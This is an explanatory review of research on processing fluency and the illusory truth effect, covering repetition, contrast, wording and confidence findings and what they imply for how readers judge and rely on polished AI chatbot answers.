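# Processing fluency, the illusory truth effect and trust in polished AI text

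## What is measured when people judge truth and rate AI answers

Processing fluency is how easy something feels to understand. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, whether or not they are true. Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 1977, when college students rated 60 statements in each of three sessions two weeks apart and rated the repeated ones as more valid. According to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), the usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Writers on AI have since applied this explanation to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They worry that readers believe polished AI text because it reads well. Polished AI text is model output that is grammatical, orderly, well formatted and easy to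 read, whether or not it is accurate.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of such an answer. The question is whether more people have been to the surface of the Moon or to the bottom of the Mariana Trench. The researchers had ChatGPT argue for the wrong side and used the result in an experiment with 308 American adults. The answer opens with its conclusion, the Moon, and cites the twelve astronauts who walked there. It then puts the number of people who have reached the deepest point of the trench at "fewer than 20", names three of them, concludes that the trench is far less visited, and ends with three links. In fact more than 20 people have been to the bottom. Even if the figure were right, it would not support the conclusion, since a number below 20 can still be larger than twelve.

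The effect of polish on how people judge AI answers depends a good deal on what a researcher measures. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants accepted wrong answers with an explanation and links 76.9% of the time, practically the same as the 78.2% for wrong answers given as one bare sentence. Many participants probably leaned towards the wrong answer before they read anything, because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. Polish did raise participants' ratings of how well a wrong answer justified itself, from an average of 2.81 for the bare sentence to 5.44 for the full version on a 7-point scale.

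### Where ease comes from

Perceptual fluency is the ease of processing text that comes from how it looks, such as its contrast, font or layout. Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in black or yellow ink on white. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, readers judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and judged the yellow ones true at chance level.

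Conceptual fluency comes from meaning, when the ideas in a statement are already active or linked in memory. A sentence about Neil Armstrong is easier to process after a paragraph on the Apollo programme than after one on tax law. Linguistic fluency comes from wording, such as common words, short sentences or rhyme. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* reviews the field and lists an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people judged rhymed aphorisms more accurate than unrhymed ones. Psychologists do not always treat wording as a separate category. In *Metacognitive experiences as information*, Schwarz and colleagues (2021) include the complexity of a message and the familiarity of its word combinations among the causes of conceptual fluency. The separate label is useful for AI text because a model can rewrite an answer in plainer words without changing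 its ideas or the look of the page.

Different sources of processing fluency feel much alike to the reader. A text may be hard to follow because the reader is tired, the light is bad or the argument makes no sense, and the feeling of difficulty does not reveal which. Schwarz and colleagues argue that people attribute the feeling to whatever explanation the task brings to mind. On this account, people judging whether a word appeared earlier read ease as familiarity, while people judging how long it stayed on the screen read the same ease as a longer display. People judging whether a claim is true may likewise read ease as truth. But when readers realise that a bad font is making a text hard to read, the difficulty stops affecting their judgement.

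*Fluency, prediction and motivation* distinguishes absolute fluency, which is processing that is fast and easy in itself, from relative fluency, which is processing that is easier than something else. Schwarz and colleagues report that the feeling of ease has more influence when ease changes from one item to the next. An experiment that mixes easy and hard items should therefore find larger effects than one that gives each person only easy or only hard items.

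### The two-phase experiment

The standard test of repetition has an exposure phase, in which people first meet some statements, and a test phase, in which they judge the truth of old and new ones. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, ran a careful version online. One of their trivia statements was "A galactic year takes 2500 terrestrial years". (A galactic year is the time the Sun takes to go once round the Milky Way, and the statement is false.)

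To choose their statements, the researchers first had 78 people rate 240 candidates from 1 ("definitely false") to 7 ("definitely true"). They kept the 64 true and 64 false statements whose average ratings were closest to the middle of the scale. Repetition then has room to move a rating either way, and few participants already know the answer.

In the exposure phase, each participant read 64 statements, one at a time, and sorted each into a topic. A statement about the galactic year, for example, belongs under science, nature and technology. Sorting makes people read each statement without having to judge whether it is true, since people who have already rated a statement's truth may just try to be consistent later. In the first test phase, immediately afterwards, participants saw 32 statements in random order, 16 from the exposure phase and 16 new ones, and rated the truth of each from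 1 to 7. Further tests came after a day, a week and a month, each with different statements.

The researchers rotated sets of statements across participants, so some people saw the statement about the galactic year in the exposure phase and others saw it only as a new item. Without that rotation, the old statements might have been rated higher only because they were more plausible to begin with. Across the four tests, repeated statements averaged 4.51 and new ones 4.13. Both averages are just above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical effect is a small shift in ratings among people who remain uncertain, not a change from disbelief to belief.

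### How to read g

A gap of 0.38 points means one thing on a 7-point scale and another on a 100-point slider. To compare studies, researchers divide the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average, and then apply a small correction. The result is the effect size g:

g = J × (average for repeated statements − average for new statements) ÷ standard deviation

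The factor J equals 1 − 3 ÷ (4(n − 1) − 1), where n is the number of participants. It corrects for the tendency to overestimate effects in small samples. With 20 people J is 0.96, and with several hundred it is almost 1. In the data from Henderson and colleagues the standard deviation is about 1.4 points, so 0.38 ÷ 1.4 gives an effect of roughly 0.27.

The best current average is a little higher, at g = 0.37 after correcting for the inflated results of small studies (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*). Suppose that ratings of new and repeated statements follow the same bell curve, except that the curve for repeated ones is shifted up by 0.37 standard deviations. The average repeated statement then scores above about 64% of new ones, and a randomly chosen repeated statement scores above a randomly chosen new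 one about 60% of the time. With no effect, both figures would be 50%. Neither percentage is a share of people fooled, and a g of 0.37 does not mean that belief rises by 37%.

### How readers judge an AI answer

In the trivia experiment, participants read a single sentence with no author and answer one question about it. AI answers run to a paragraph or more and come from a system with a name and a reputation, and readers consider different questions about them.

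The simplest method is to have a person rate a single answer on its own. Kim and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that the response from "Theta", their invented chatbot, "offers good justification for its answer", and whether it contained information that helped them decide. Ratings are easy to collect and pick up small differences, but it is hard to know what they are based on. A reader may give a high rating because the answer gives sound reasons, because it is clearly written, or because it includes a row of links that she has not opened.

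Another method is to show readers two answers side by side and have them choose one. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had people pick the more trustworthy of two responses from systems that look up documents before they write. Asking for a choice avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently. It also lets readers compare how easy the answers are to process, and on Schwarz and colleagues' account, ease should have the most influence when people can make that comparison. But a choice does not show whether the reader believes either answer, since she may doubt both. Developers often train models on such preferences, and Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots explain themselves by default probably because people like verbose responses.

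The remaining method measures behaviour. Reliance means that the reader adopts the answer, and overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT itself in June 2024. The chatbot's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and in 9 of them the person submitted the wrong answer, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7. Reliance is closest to what people worry about, but it is hard to separate from prior belief, because a person who already held the wrong belief will agree with a wrong answer without having relied on it. The level of agreement is therefore not very informative until the researcher compares it with agreement on a different version of the same answer.

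People's ratings of an AI answer and their agreement with it can move in opposite directions. Among wrong answers with no explanation, adding three links raised the justification rating from 2.81 to 3.90 and people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43, but agreement with the wrong answer fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. A researcher who collected only ratings would have concluded that links make wrong answers more convincing.

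The split makes sense once belief, approval and trust are distinguished. Belief concerns a single claim, such as the one about the Moon, and a reader can hold it for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A reader who gives a high rating approves of the answer as a piece of work. As Łajewska and Balog point out, a person may find a well-structured summary useful for a quick overview without trusting it for a critical decision. Trust in the source is an attitude towards the system that the reader carries from one answer to the next. *LLM or Human?* (2026) distinguishes that attitude from reliance, which is behaviour, and from trustworthiness, which is the system's actual quality.

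Besides making statements seem truer, repetition makes people like them more and see them as more important, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* notes that most studies of illusory truth never check whether repetition raises truth ratings in particular. Some of the effect they record may therefore be a general tendency to rate repeated statements more favorably. Ratings of AI answers are more open to this doubt because the questions are broader.

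### What polish consists of

Polish has several parts, which could affect readers for different reasons. The table lists possible reasons for each part, as hypotheses for experiments to test.

| Part | What varies | Possible route through ease or familiarity | Possible other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Headings, bullets, bold type, paragraph breaks | The text is easier to scan | It looks like careful professional work |
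| Length | Number of words | More room to restate the claim and its ideas | It seems thorough |
| Wording | Common or rare words, short or long sentences | The text is easier to understand | The tone seems warm or sure |
| Explanations | Reasons and supporting details | Details connect the answer to things the reader knows | Reasons count as evidence, good or bad |
| Citations | Links and names of sources | Very little | The reader can check, or assumes that someone has |

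The length, layout and explanation of an AI answer tend to vary together. When Kim and colleagues put their questions to ChatGPT without further instructions, the answers ran from 48 to 213 words, some as paragraphs and others as lists. To keep the layout constant, the researchers then had the model write a single paragraph of at most 180 words. The Moon answer therefore has no headings or bullets, and is organized only by its sequence of verdict, figures and conclusion. Length still varied, because an answer without an explanation was one sentence and an answer with one was a full paragraph. The measured effect of an explanation therefore includes any effect of length.

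Tone is similarly hard to study on its own. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested warmth and personal context in a chatbot's answers. Personal context made the answers 21 words longer on average, while warmth did not change their length. Both made the text easier to read by the Flesch reading ease score, which is higher for shorter sentences and words, so the experiment was partly testing readability. The combined effect of warmth and personal context remained after the researchers added length and readability to their statistical model. Such adjustment helps, but it provides weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one part and keeps the others fixed.

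Some parts of polish may affect trust in AI answers through ease or familiarity, and others through something else, such as the content of a reason or an impression of expertise. Comparing true answers with false ones can help separate these effects. Ease alone should raise agreement with both, since a false sentence can be just as easy to read as a true one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to answers with no explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 73.4% but lowered agreement with wrong ones, which ease alone would not predict. Explanations raised agreement with both, which is consistent with an effect of ease but equally consistent with readers taking a plausible reason at face value.

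## How repetition makes a statement seem truer

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, chose plausible statements about politics, sports and the arts that few college students were likely to know. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, give two examples: the true statement that lithium is the lightest of all metals, and the false one that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials. (The capybara is a rodent.) Truth ratings rose only for statements repeated from one session to the next, whether they were true or false. Hasher and colleagues concluded that people judge whether a plausible statement is true partly by how often they have met it.

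### A small average with a wide spread

Ye and colleagues pooled 182 studies done since then, from 99 articles, with 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. They included only studies in which people judged whether statements were true, rather than whether they agreed with them, and had encountered each repeated statement once before the test. An older meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues covered 51 studies up to 2006 and estimated an effect size between 0.39 and 0.50, depending on the method.

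Small studies of the illusory truth effect tend to report larger effects than big ones, as one would expect if researchers mostly publish small studies when they find an effect. An earlier review found that 96% of studies of the effect reported a statistically significant result. Ye and colleagues corrected for the larger effects in small studies by fitting a line that relates each effect to its imprecision (the square of its standard error) and reading off the value for a perfectly precise study. This gave the g of 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Many articles did not report the figures needed to calculate an effect size exactly, so the researchers had to fill in 136 standard deviations and 282 correlations. When they used the most extreme plausible values instead of typical ones, the estimate stayed between 0.35 and 0.44.

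The average is therefore fairly secure, but the effects behind it vary widely. The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply that true effects differ between comparisons with a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average. If they followed a bell curve, about a fifth of them would be below zero, meaning that repetition made statements seem less true. Some of these negative effects have a known cause, since 40 of the 366 effects come from experiments that gave people a sign, at first reading, that a statement was false. Together, the study features that the researchers coded explain about 37% of the variation between studies. Ye and colleagues also point out that the correction for small studies works less well when effects vary this much.

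The table gives their estimates for several of these features. The figures are raw subgroup averages, so two rows may differ because the studies behind them differ in other ways as well.

| Feature | Subgroup | g (95% interval) | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Trivia and other plain statements | 0.41 (0.33 to 0.48) | 309 |
| | News headlines | 0.17 (0.01 to 0.34) | 43 |
| Wording at test | Identical | 0.36 (0.29 to 0.44) | 350 |
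| | Reworded, same meaning | 0.63 (0.35 to 0.91) | 16 |
| Actual truth | True | 0.46 (0.36 to 0.56) | 83 |
| | False | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.42) | 81 |
| Delay before test | None | 0.46 (0.35 to 0.56) | 135 |
| | Minutes to one day | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.43) | 138 |
| | Two days to one week | 0.36 (0.21 to 0.50) | 47 |
| | More than one week | 0.25 (0.06 to 0.44) | 41 |

Repetition has less than half the effect on belief in headlines that it has on belief in trivia. Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers often do not choose headlines of uncertain truth, so participants have more to go on than a feeling. They also suggest that the look of a social media post may make readers more skeptical. Either way, the trivia figure is probably too high for material that readers can judge on other grounds.

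The difference between the effects of repetition on true and false statements is not statistically reliable once the other features are taken into account. Repetition raises the perceived truth of both by about the same amount, as in the 1977 study, so it does not help people tell them apart.

Of these features, rewording matters most for AI text, because a chatbot that returns to a point usually puts it in different words. The illusory truth effect does not seem to depend on seeing the same words again. But the estimate for reworded statements rests on only 16 effect sizes, and their apparent advantage over identical wording disappears when the researchers adjust for other features. The safest reading is that paraphrasing a statement makes it seem truer at least roughly as much as repeating it word for word does.

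### More repetitions, longer delays

Ye and colleagues' average describes a single earlier encounter, because they left out experiments that showed a statement several times before the test. Hassan and Barber tested the effect of many more repetitions. In their second experiment, participants saw trivia statements such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days" for four seconds each and rated how interesting they were. Each statement appeared 1, 9, 18 or 27 times, in random order, over a session of more than an hour. All the statements were true, because the researchers did not want to leave anyone with false beliefs. A week later, 57 people rated these statements and new ones for truth on a scale from 1 to 6.

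New statements averaged 3.64. Statements participants had seen once averaged 4.26, those seen nine times 4.78, and those seen 27 times 4.87. So the first showing added 0.62 points, the next eight together added 0.52, and the 18 after that added 0.09. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 51 participants and up to nine showings, the averages rose similarly, from 3.76 for new statements to 4.27 after one showing and 4.69 after nine.

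Hassan and Barber describe the relationship as logarithmic, which means that each additional showing adds less than the one before but the total never stops rising. For most participants, truth ratings did follow the logarithm of the number of showings more closely than the number itself. But a straight line is a weak comparison, and the ratings flatten out faster than a logarithm would. On their scale, the logarithm of the number of showings plus one, the step from 9 to 27 showings is larger than the step from none to one. It should therefore have added more than the 0.62 points that the first showing added, but it added only 0.09. Hassan and Barber note that the ratings seem to level off after nine showings.

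The samples are small, and only a little over half of those who finished the first session were in the analysis. Still, the finding that the first encounter produces most of the increase in perceived truth agrees with older research. Hassan and Barber cite an experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which ratings rose clearly between the first and second of six sessions but not reliably after that.

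Repetition can also backfire when readers notice it. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The interview stated one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations. According to the researchers' statistical model, repetition made the claim more believable. But it also made readers suspect that the founder was trying to persuade them, which lowered their trust in him and their belief in the claim. A chatbot's answer that makes the same point in its opening, bullets and summary is more like this interview than a shuffled list of trivia.

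The clearest evidence of how the effect changes with time comes from Henderson and colleagues, who tested the same people at four delays. On a 7-point scale, participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.68 points immediately after the exposure phase, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Ratings of new statements stayed at about 4.1, so the gap narrowed only because ratings of repeated statements fell from 4.80 to 4.28. The share of participants who rated repeated statements higher on average fell from 75% to 61%. After a month, the effect of a single reading was still detectable, but only about a fifth of its original size.

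The meta-analyses show this decline much less clearly. Dechêne and colleagues found no relationship between delay and the size of the effect. In the data that Ye and colleagues collected, the effect is largest with no delay and smallest after more than a week, but the steps in between are irregular. Comparisons across studies are weak evidence because studies with long delays also differ in their statements, tasks and participants. Experiments that vary the delay do not all agree either. Henderson and colleagues cite one by Nadarevic and Erdfelder that found no effect after ten minutes and a clear one after a week, and another by Silva and colleagues that found the opposite pattern. Henderson and colleagues' own experiment deserves more weight because it was much larger and they registered its design and analysis in advance.

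### Why it may matter that old and new statements are mixed

In nearly all of this research, each participant judges a list that mixes repeated statements with new ones. *The face of illusory truth* (Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Dechêne and colleagues in which the effect appeared only with such mixed lists. This fits the idea that the effect depends on relative fluency, meaning how easy a statement is to process compared with the others. Hassan and Barber used mixed lists to make the effect more likely to appear.

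The alternative is a between-participant design, in which one group judges only repeated statements and another group only new ones. Of the 366 effect sizes that Ye and colleagues collected, five come from such designs. Their average is 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which includes no effect, a reversed effect, and an effect well above the overall average. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the two designs, but with only five between-participant effect sizes, they were unlikely to detect one.

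Even a clear null result from separate groups would be ambiguous. Repetition might not affect belief unless new statements are there for comparison, or it might raise belief in the whole list while participants adjust to the general level and still spread their ratings around the middle of the scale. These explanations are hard to tell apart with a rating scale.

Mixed lists represent a news feed fairly well, because familiar claims appear there among unfamiliar ones, but they represent one person reading one chatbot answer less well. For the chatbot case, 0.37 is best treated as an upper estimate until someone runs larger studies with separate groups.

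### Ease misread as truth

The first half of the usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and there is good evidence for it. In a 2025 experiment, Stump and colleagues had 75 students read statements, then judge the truth of a mix of repeated and new ones ten minutes and a week later. The students judged repeated statements faster. Electrodes on their faces also showed that the muscle that draws the eyebrows together in a frown, which tends to tense with mental effort and unpleasant feelings, was more relaxed when they read repeated statements. Both signs of ease faded over the week, and so did the effect on truth judgments.

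The step from ease to truth is harder to establish, because something else could cause both faster reading and higher truth ratings. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, tested this step by trying to change how people interpret ease. He proposed that ease makes a statement seem truer only because people have learned from experience that easy statements are more often true than hard ones. Psychologists use the term cue validity for how well ease separates true statements from false ones in a given environment. If people learned to associate ease with truth, they should also be able to learn to associate it with falsehood.

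Unkelbach trained participants on statements that were false when their colour stood out clearly from the background and true when the colour was harder to read. Participants then judged easy-to-read statements to be less true, and they did the same with statements that were easy to process because they had been repeated. This is the best evidence that ease itself affects the judgment, because the training did not cover repetition. A theory that repetition simply strengthens belief would not predict this reversal.

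This carry-over has not always appeared. In a later pair of experiments, people found it harder to learn that ease signals falsehood when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour. When the researchers varied colour and repetition together, people who had learned this link from colour did not extend it to repetition. Repetition may therefore contribute something besides a general feeling of ease.

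Other work supports the view that people interpret the feeling according to the situation. In *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach report three experiments in which repetition could make statements seem more fake as well as more true. Familiarity can make a claim sound right, but it can also make it sound like something that has been going around.

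Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, tried to take the judgment apart with a diffusion model, a mathematical description of how people make quick choices between two options. The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence that drifts, with random jolts, until it reaches one of two boundaries, here "true" and "false":

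x(t) = z + v × t + noise

In this formula, x(t) is the total after t seconds, z is the starting point and v is the drift rate. A drift rate well above zero means evidence for "true" builds up quickly. A starting point close to the "true" boundary means the person leans towards that answer before weighing much evidence, which is a form of response bias. The model also includes a nondecision time for everything else, such as reading the words and pressing the key. Because these quantities affect the pattern of answers and response times in different ways, researchers can estimate each from the data.

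In the first experiment, with 75 participants, repetition made evidence for "true" accumulate faster, moved the starting point towards "true", and shortened nondecision time. All three effects were smaller after a week than after ten minutes. Stump and colleagues interpret the faster accumulation as a sign of conceptual fluency and the shorter nondecision time as a sign of perceptual fluency.

The second experiment, with 81 participants, complicates this account. Participants read a question and then judged whether a one-word answer was correct, so the researchers could time the reading separately from the decision. People read repeated questions faster. When the researchers modelled only the time spent on the answer, repetition still made people lean towards "true" but no longer made evidence build up faster. The faster build-up returned when they included the reading time. Stump and colleagues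 suggest that people may begin to gather evidence while reading the question.

If that is right, much of the effect is in place before the reader reaches the part of the statement that could be wrong. A familiar question disposes people to accept the answer that follows, but it does not seem to make them better at weighing that answer. The diffusion model cannot show what the early evidence is. It could be a feeling of ease, a memory of having seen the question, or related knowledge coming to mind.

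### Recognition

People might also reason, more or less consciously, that a claim they have heard before probably has some truth to it. On this explanation, believing that a statement is familiar matters more than how smoothly it reads. Henderson and colleagues note some older findings that support this, in which thinking a statement is repeated may matter more than whether it really is. Ozubko and Fugelsang describe a consensus that the illusion can occur without any repetition, as long as something makes the statements feel familiar.

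In the most direct test of belief without actual repetition, *Truth by repetition… without repetition*, Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach told participants that certain statements were repeated when they were not. Across two experiments with 468 people, this affected truth judgments, but less than real repetition did. Believing that a statement has come up before therefore explains only part of the effect.

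Repetition can make a statement seem truer even when people don't clearly remember seeing it before. *Reading is believing* (2011) describes five experiments in which students read statements from a reliable and an unreliable source. Repeated statements seemed more valid whichever source they came from, even when the students remembered little about the statements or who had made them.

In *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, Unkelbach and Stahl used one statistical model to separate the two explanations, deliberate recollection and an automatic increase in ease of processing. Their second experiment showed that people can still change how they interpret this ease, so using it as evidence is not automatic.

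Henderson and colleagues found that the effect was largest immediately after the exposure phase and shrank from then on. This counts against two further ideas about memory. If people forget where they read a statement and credit it to a better source, the effect should grow as memories of the experiment fade. If people discount the ease of reading a statement when they can see that it comes from repetition, the effect should be weakest at the start, when repetition is most obvious.

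### More links in memory

In *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, Unkelbach and Rom (2017) propose that a statement's words bring up related items in memory, called references. The statement seems true when it has many references and these fit together. Reading the statement once links its parts, so on a second reading there are more links and they are more coherent.

Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, illustrate the idea with the false claim that the California condor is the world's largest bird of prey. A reader may know that California has large birds of prey and that condors are big, and these facts support one another. The same claim about the California sparrow hawk also refers to a place, a bird and a size, but the references clash because people don't think of sparrow hawks as large. Coherence can thus make a false statement seem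 true without repetition.

On this theory, ease is mostly a by-product, because a well-connected statement is also easy to process. The two explanations therefore lead to the same predictions in most experiments, but their predictions differ when someone reads a statement that contradicts an earlier one. The contradiction uses nearly the same words and ideas, so it should be easier to process than a wholly new statement, and should seem truer if ease matters. If links matter, it should seem less true, because the earlier statement connected the same items in a way that conflicts with it.

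*Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) summarises a test that Unkelbach and Rom ran with 89 participants. Participants responded faster to statements that contradicted ones they had read than to new statements, yet rated the contradictions less true. Mistaking ease of processing for truth cannot by itself explain both results. In another of the experiments, statements participants had not read seemed truer to them when implied by something they had read.

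Mikell and Powell point out a weakness in this evidence. Unkelbach and Rom had not told participants beforehand that some of the statements were false. People asked to rate how interesting statements are may reasonably assume that the statements are true, and would then be right to doubt anything that contradicts them. Mikell and Powell therefore ran three experiments, with more than a thousand participants in total, and made clear at the start that the statements might be false.

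They also made the logical connection less direct. One false premise was "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986". Later, participants judged the true statement "The space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003". The sentences share few words, and to see the conflict a reader has to infer that Columbia had a crew who died after the Challenger explosion. Another false premise was that the Tour de France had been held every year since 1903, which implies that it was held during both world wars.

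In all three experiments, reading a premise raised ratings of statements that followed from it and lowered ratings of statements that it ruled out. The researchers' model separately estimated any general boost from having met the topic before, which would raise ratings of both kinds of statement. That boost was small, and its interval included zero each time. The effect of the logical connection was more reliable but not large, at 0.17, 0.38 and 0.14 on the model's scale, and two of the three intervals only just excluded zero. In the second experiment, the ordinary effect of repetition on the premises themselves was 0.52 on the same scale.

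The results favour the theory of links over ease alone, but they also fit another explanation. Mikell and Powell discuss the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people at first believe any idea they take in and have to make an effort to reject it. Someone who had briefly believed the claim about astronauts would draw the same inferences. On both views, repetition changes what people think about the world as well as how a sentence feels. A false claim can then affect judgments about other claims, including differently worded ones on a related subject.

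Ease may still play a part, since Unkelbach's reversal is hard to explain without it, but ease alone does not readily explain the findings about contradictions. The meta-analysis cannot settle how much ease and other factors each contribute because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, the study features they could code do not correspond to the points on which the theories differ.

### Confidence and the credibility of the source

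Repetition also makes people surer of their judgments. Stump and colleagues (2024) analysed 29,490 judgments from 247 people, who marked each statement as true or false and then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. One of the three data sets comes from the same 75 students as the study of facial muscles. After ten minutes, average confidence was between 2.7 and 3.0 for new statements and 0.62 to 0.75 points higher for repeated ones, depending on the data set. After a week, the difference had shrunk to between 0.15 and 0.30 points.

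Repetition raised people's confidence most when they judged a statement true, but also when they judged it false. This is a little surprising if ease works only as a sign of truth, because a person who rejects a statement that feels right should be less sure of the decision. It makes more sense if repetition also makes judging easier, whichever way the judgment goes. These results did not differ systematically between true and false statements, so the added confidence was no guide to accuracy.

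Repetition may also make the person who makes a statement seem more credible. In *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility*, Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach showed 90 people 40 statements, half of them repeated, from 40 different individuals. Participants found the repeated statements truer and the people who had made them more credible. In a second experiment, with 65 participants, the credibility carried over to new statements from the same people. In a third, with 180, the effect did not appear when participants had not rated truth at the start, but in a fourth, with 435, it appeared whether or not they had.

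If the same holds for chatbots, a user who repeatedly sees familiar claims in a system's answers could come to trust it on new subjects without ever checking an answer. But the sources in these experiments were individual people in a laboratory task, and repetition in a more natural setting can have the opposite effect, as it did for the founder of the microcredit scheme. How often a claim is repeated may also matter more than how many people make it. Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues (2012), in *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation*, found that people were more confident in the accuracy of eyewitnesses when claims were repeated, but not when the claims came from more witnesses.

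## Whether easy reading alone makes a statement seem truer

A statement is easier to read the second time, but by then the reader also has a memory of it and new mental links between its parts. Any of these could make the statement seem truer. To test the effect of ease alone, researchers need to make a statement easier to process without showing it to people beforehand. They have tried changing the text's colour, font and wording, and putting a picture beside it.

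*Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2021) reports that knowing a piece of information is true makes it feel easier to process. If readers find the statements they believe easy, the belief may therefore have come first. Comparing statements people find easy with statements they find hard would not show whether easy reading alone makes a statement seem truer.

### Colour contrast

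In Reber and Schwarz's 1999 experiment with black and yellow ink, people saw each statement only once, so memory of an earlier reading cannot explain why the black ones seemed truer. The effect was small, with a Cohen's d of 0.13. Cohen's d is the same measure as g without the correction for small samples. On the bell curves used earlier for repetition, the average easy-to-read statement would score above about 55% of hard-to-read ones, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

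Researchers need a large sample to detect an effect as small as 0.13. Suppose each participant judges both easy-to-read and hard-to-read statements, and participants' average ratings of the two kinds correlate at 0.5. Researchers then need about 470 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, compared with about 60 for the average repetition effect of 0.37. Studies with fewer than 470 will often miss the smaller effect even if it is real, and those that detect it will tend to overestimate it.

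Contrast might matter more when it changes suddenly. A reader who has struggled through several pale statements finds a crisp one easier to read than expected. According to the discrepancy-attribution hypothesis, people look for an explanation of this surprise and may conclude that the statement is true. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) tested this idea and reported that such changes in contrast affected truth judgments.

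Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce this result in two online studies, one of them preregistered. They showed statements in blocks of low or high contrast and varied the length of the blocks, since a switch to easy text should be more surprising after a longer run of hard text. In one condition, participants also completed a colour calibration phase, because the same two colours can look quite different on different screens.

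Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so higher contrast did make reading easier. But they did not rate those statements as truer, and sudden switches from hard to easy text made no difference either. Aktepe and Heck combined their two experiments with the published ones in a meta-analysis and concluded that the effect of contrast on truth judgments may be less robust than researchers had thought.

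The two null results seriously weaken the case for the contrast effect, but they do not show that the effect is zero. Unless the samples are very large, two null results are compatible with a true effect of 0.13. Reading speed is also an indirect measure of how easy a text feels. However, researchers are more likely to publish a contrast experiment that works, which would make the older results look stronger than they should.

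The contrast effect also seems more fragile than the repetition effect when people think harder. Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello varied people's available mental capacity and their motivation to be accurate while judging statements. When both were high, the repetition effect shrank, but the contrast effect reversed, and people rated the hard-to-read statements as truer. This may be because careful readers easily notice an odd text colour and correct for it too much.

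### Truth and beauty

Psychologists disagree about whether it matters why a statement is easy to process. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, argues that people judge both beauty and truth partly by how easily they process something. On this view, clear type or having read a sentence before can make it seem prettier or truer, depending on which quality the reader is judging.

Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, propose instead that people use the kind of ease that suits the question. Conceptual fluency should matter more for judgments of truth, and perceptual fluency for judgments of beauty, because a statement's truth depends on its meaning and its beauty on its appearance.

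Research on memory gives some support for this. Lanska and colleagues made some words in a memory test easier to see, by flashing the same word first, and others easier to understand, by putting them in a context that made them predictable. Ease of seeing had the larger effect when people judged whether they had studied that exact word, while ease of understanding had the larger effect when they judged whether it was a synonym of a studied word.

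To test the proposal for truth, Vogel and colleagues varied both kinds of ease in the same statements. In their first experiment, 264 people online read 28 trivia statements in black on white and rated how interesting they were. They then saw 56 statements, of which half were new and half repeated the earlier ones in different words and a different font, so that the meaning was familiar but the look was not. For example, "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" became "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys". Half of the old statements and half of the new ones had low contrast with the background, and the rest had high contrast. One group rated how true each statement was and the other rated how pretty it was, both on six-point scales.

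People who knew in advance that they only had to judge prettiness could have stopped reading the statements. In a second experiment, 102 participants therefore saw each statement for five seconds and learned only after it disappeared whether to judge its truth or its prettiness. The table shows how many points each change added to the average rating.

| Judgment | Experiment | Added by repeating the content | Added by high contrast |
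|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | First | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Truth | Second | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Beauty | First | No reliable effect | 1.00 |
| Beauty | Second | 0.16 | 1.28 |

Repetition affected truth ratings about four times as much as contrast did in the first experiment, and more than three times as much in the second. Contrast affected beauty ratings far more than repetition did.

High contrast did make statements seem slightly truer in both experiments. Its effect size follows roughly from the published figures, because the standard deviation equals the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of participants. In the first experiment, 132 people rated truth and the standard errors were 0.06 and 0.07 points:

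standard deviation ≈ 0.065 × √132 ≈ 0.75

Dividing 0.10 by 0.75 gives about 0.13, which matches the effect Reber and Schwarz found. The same calculation for the second experiment gives roughly 0.35.

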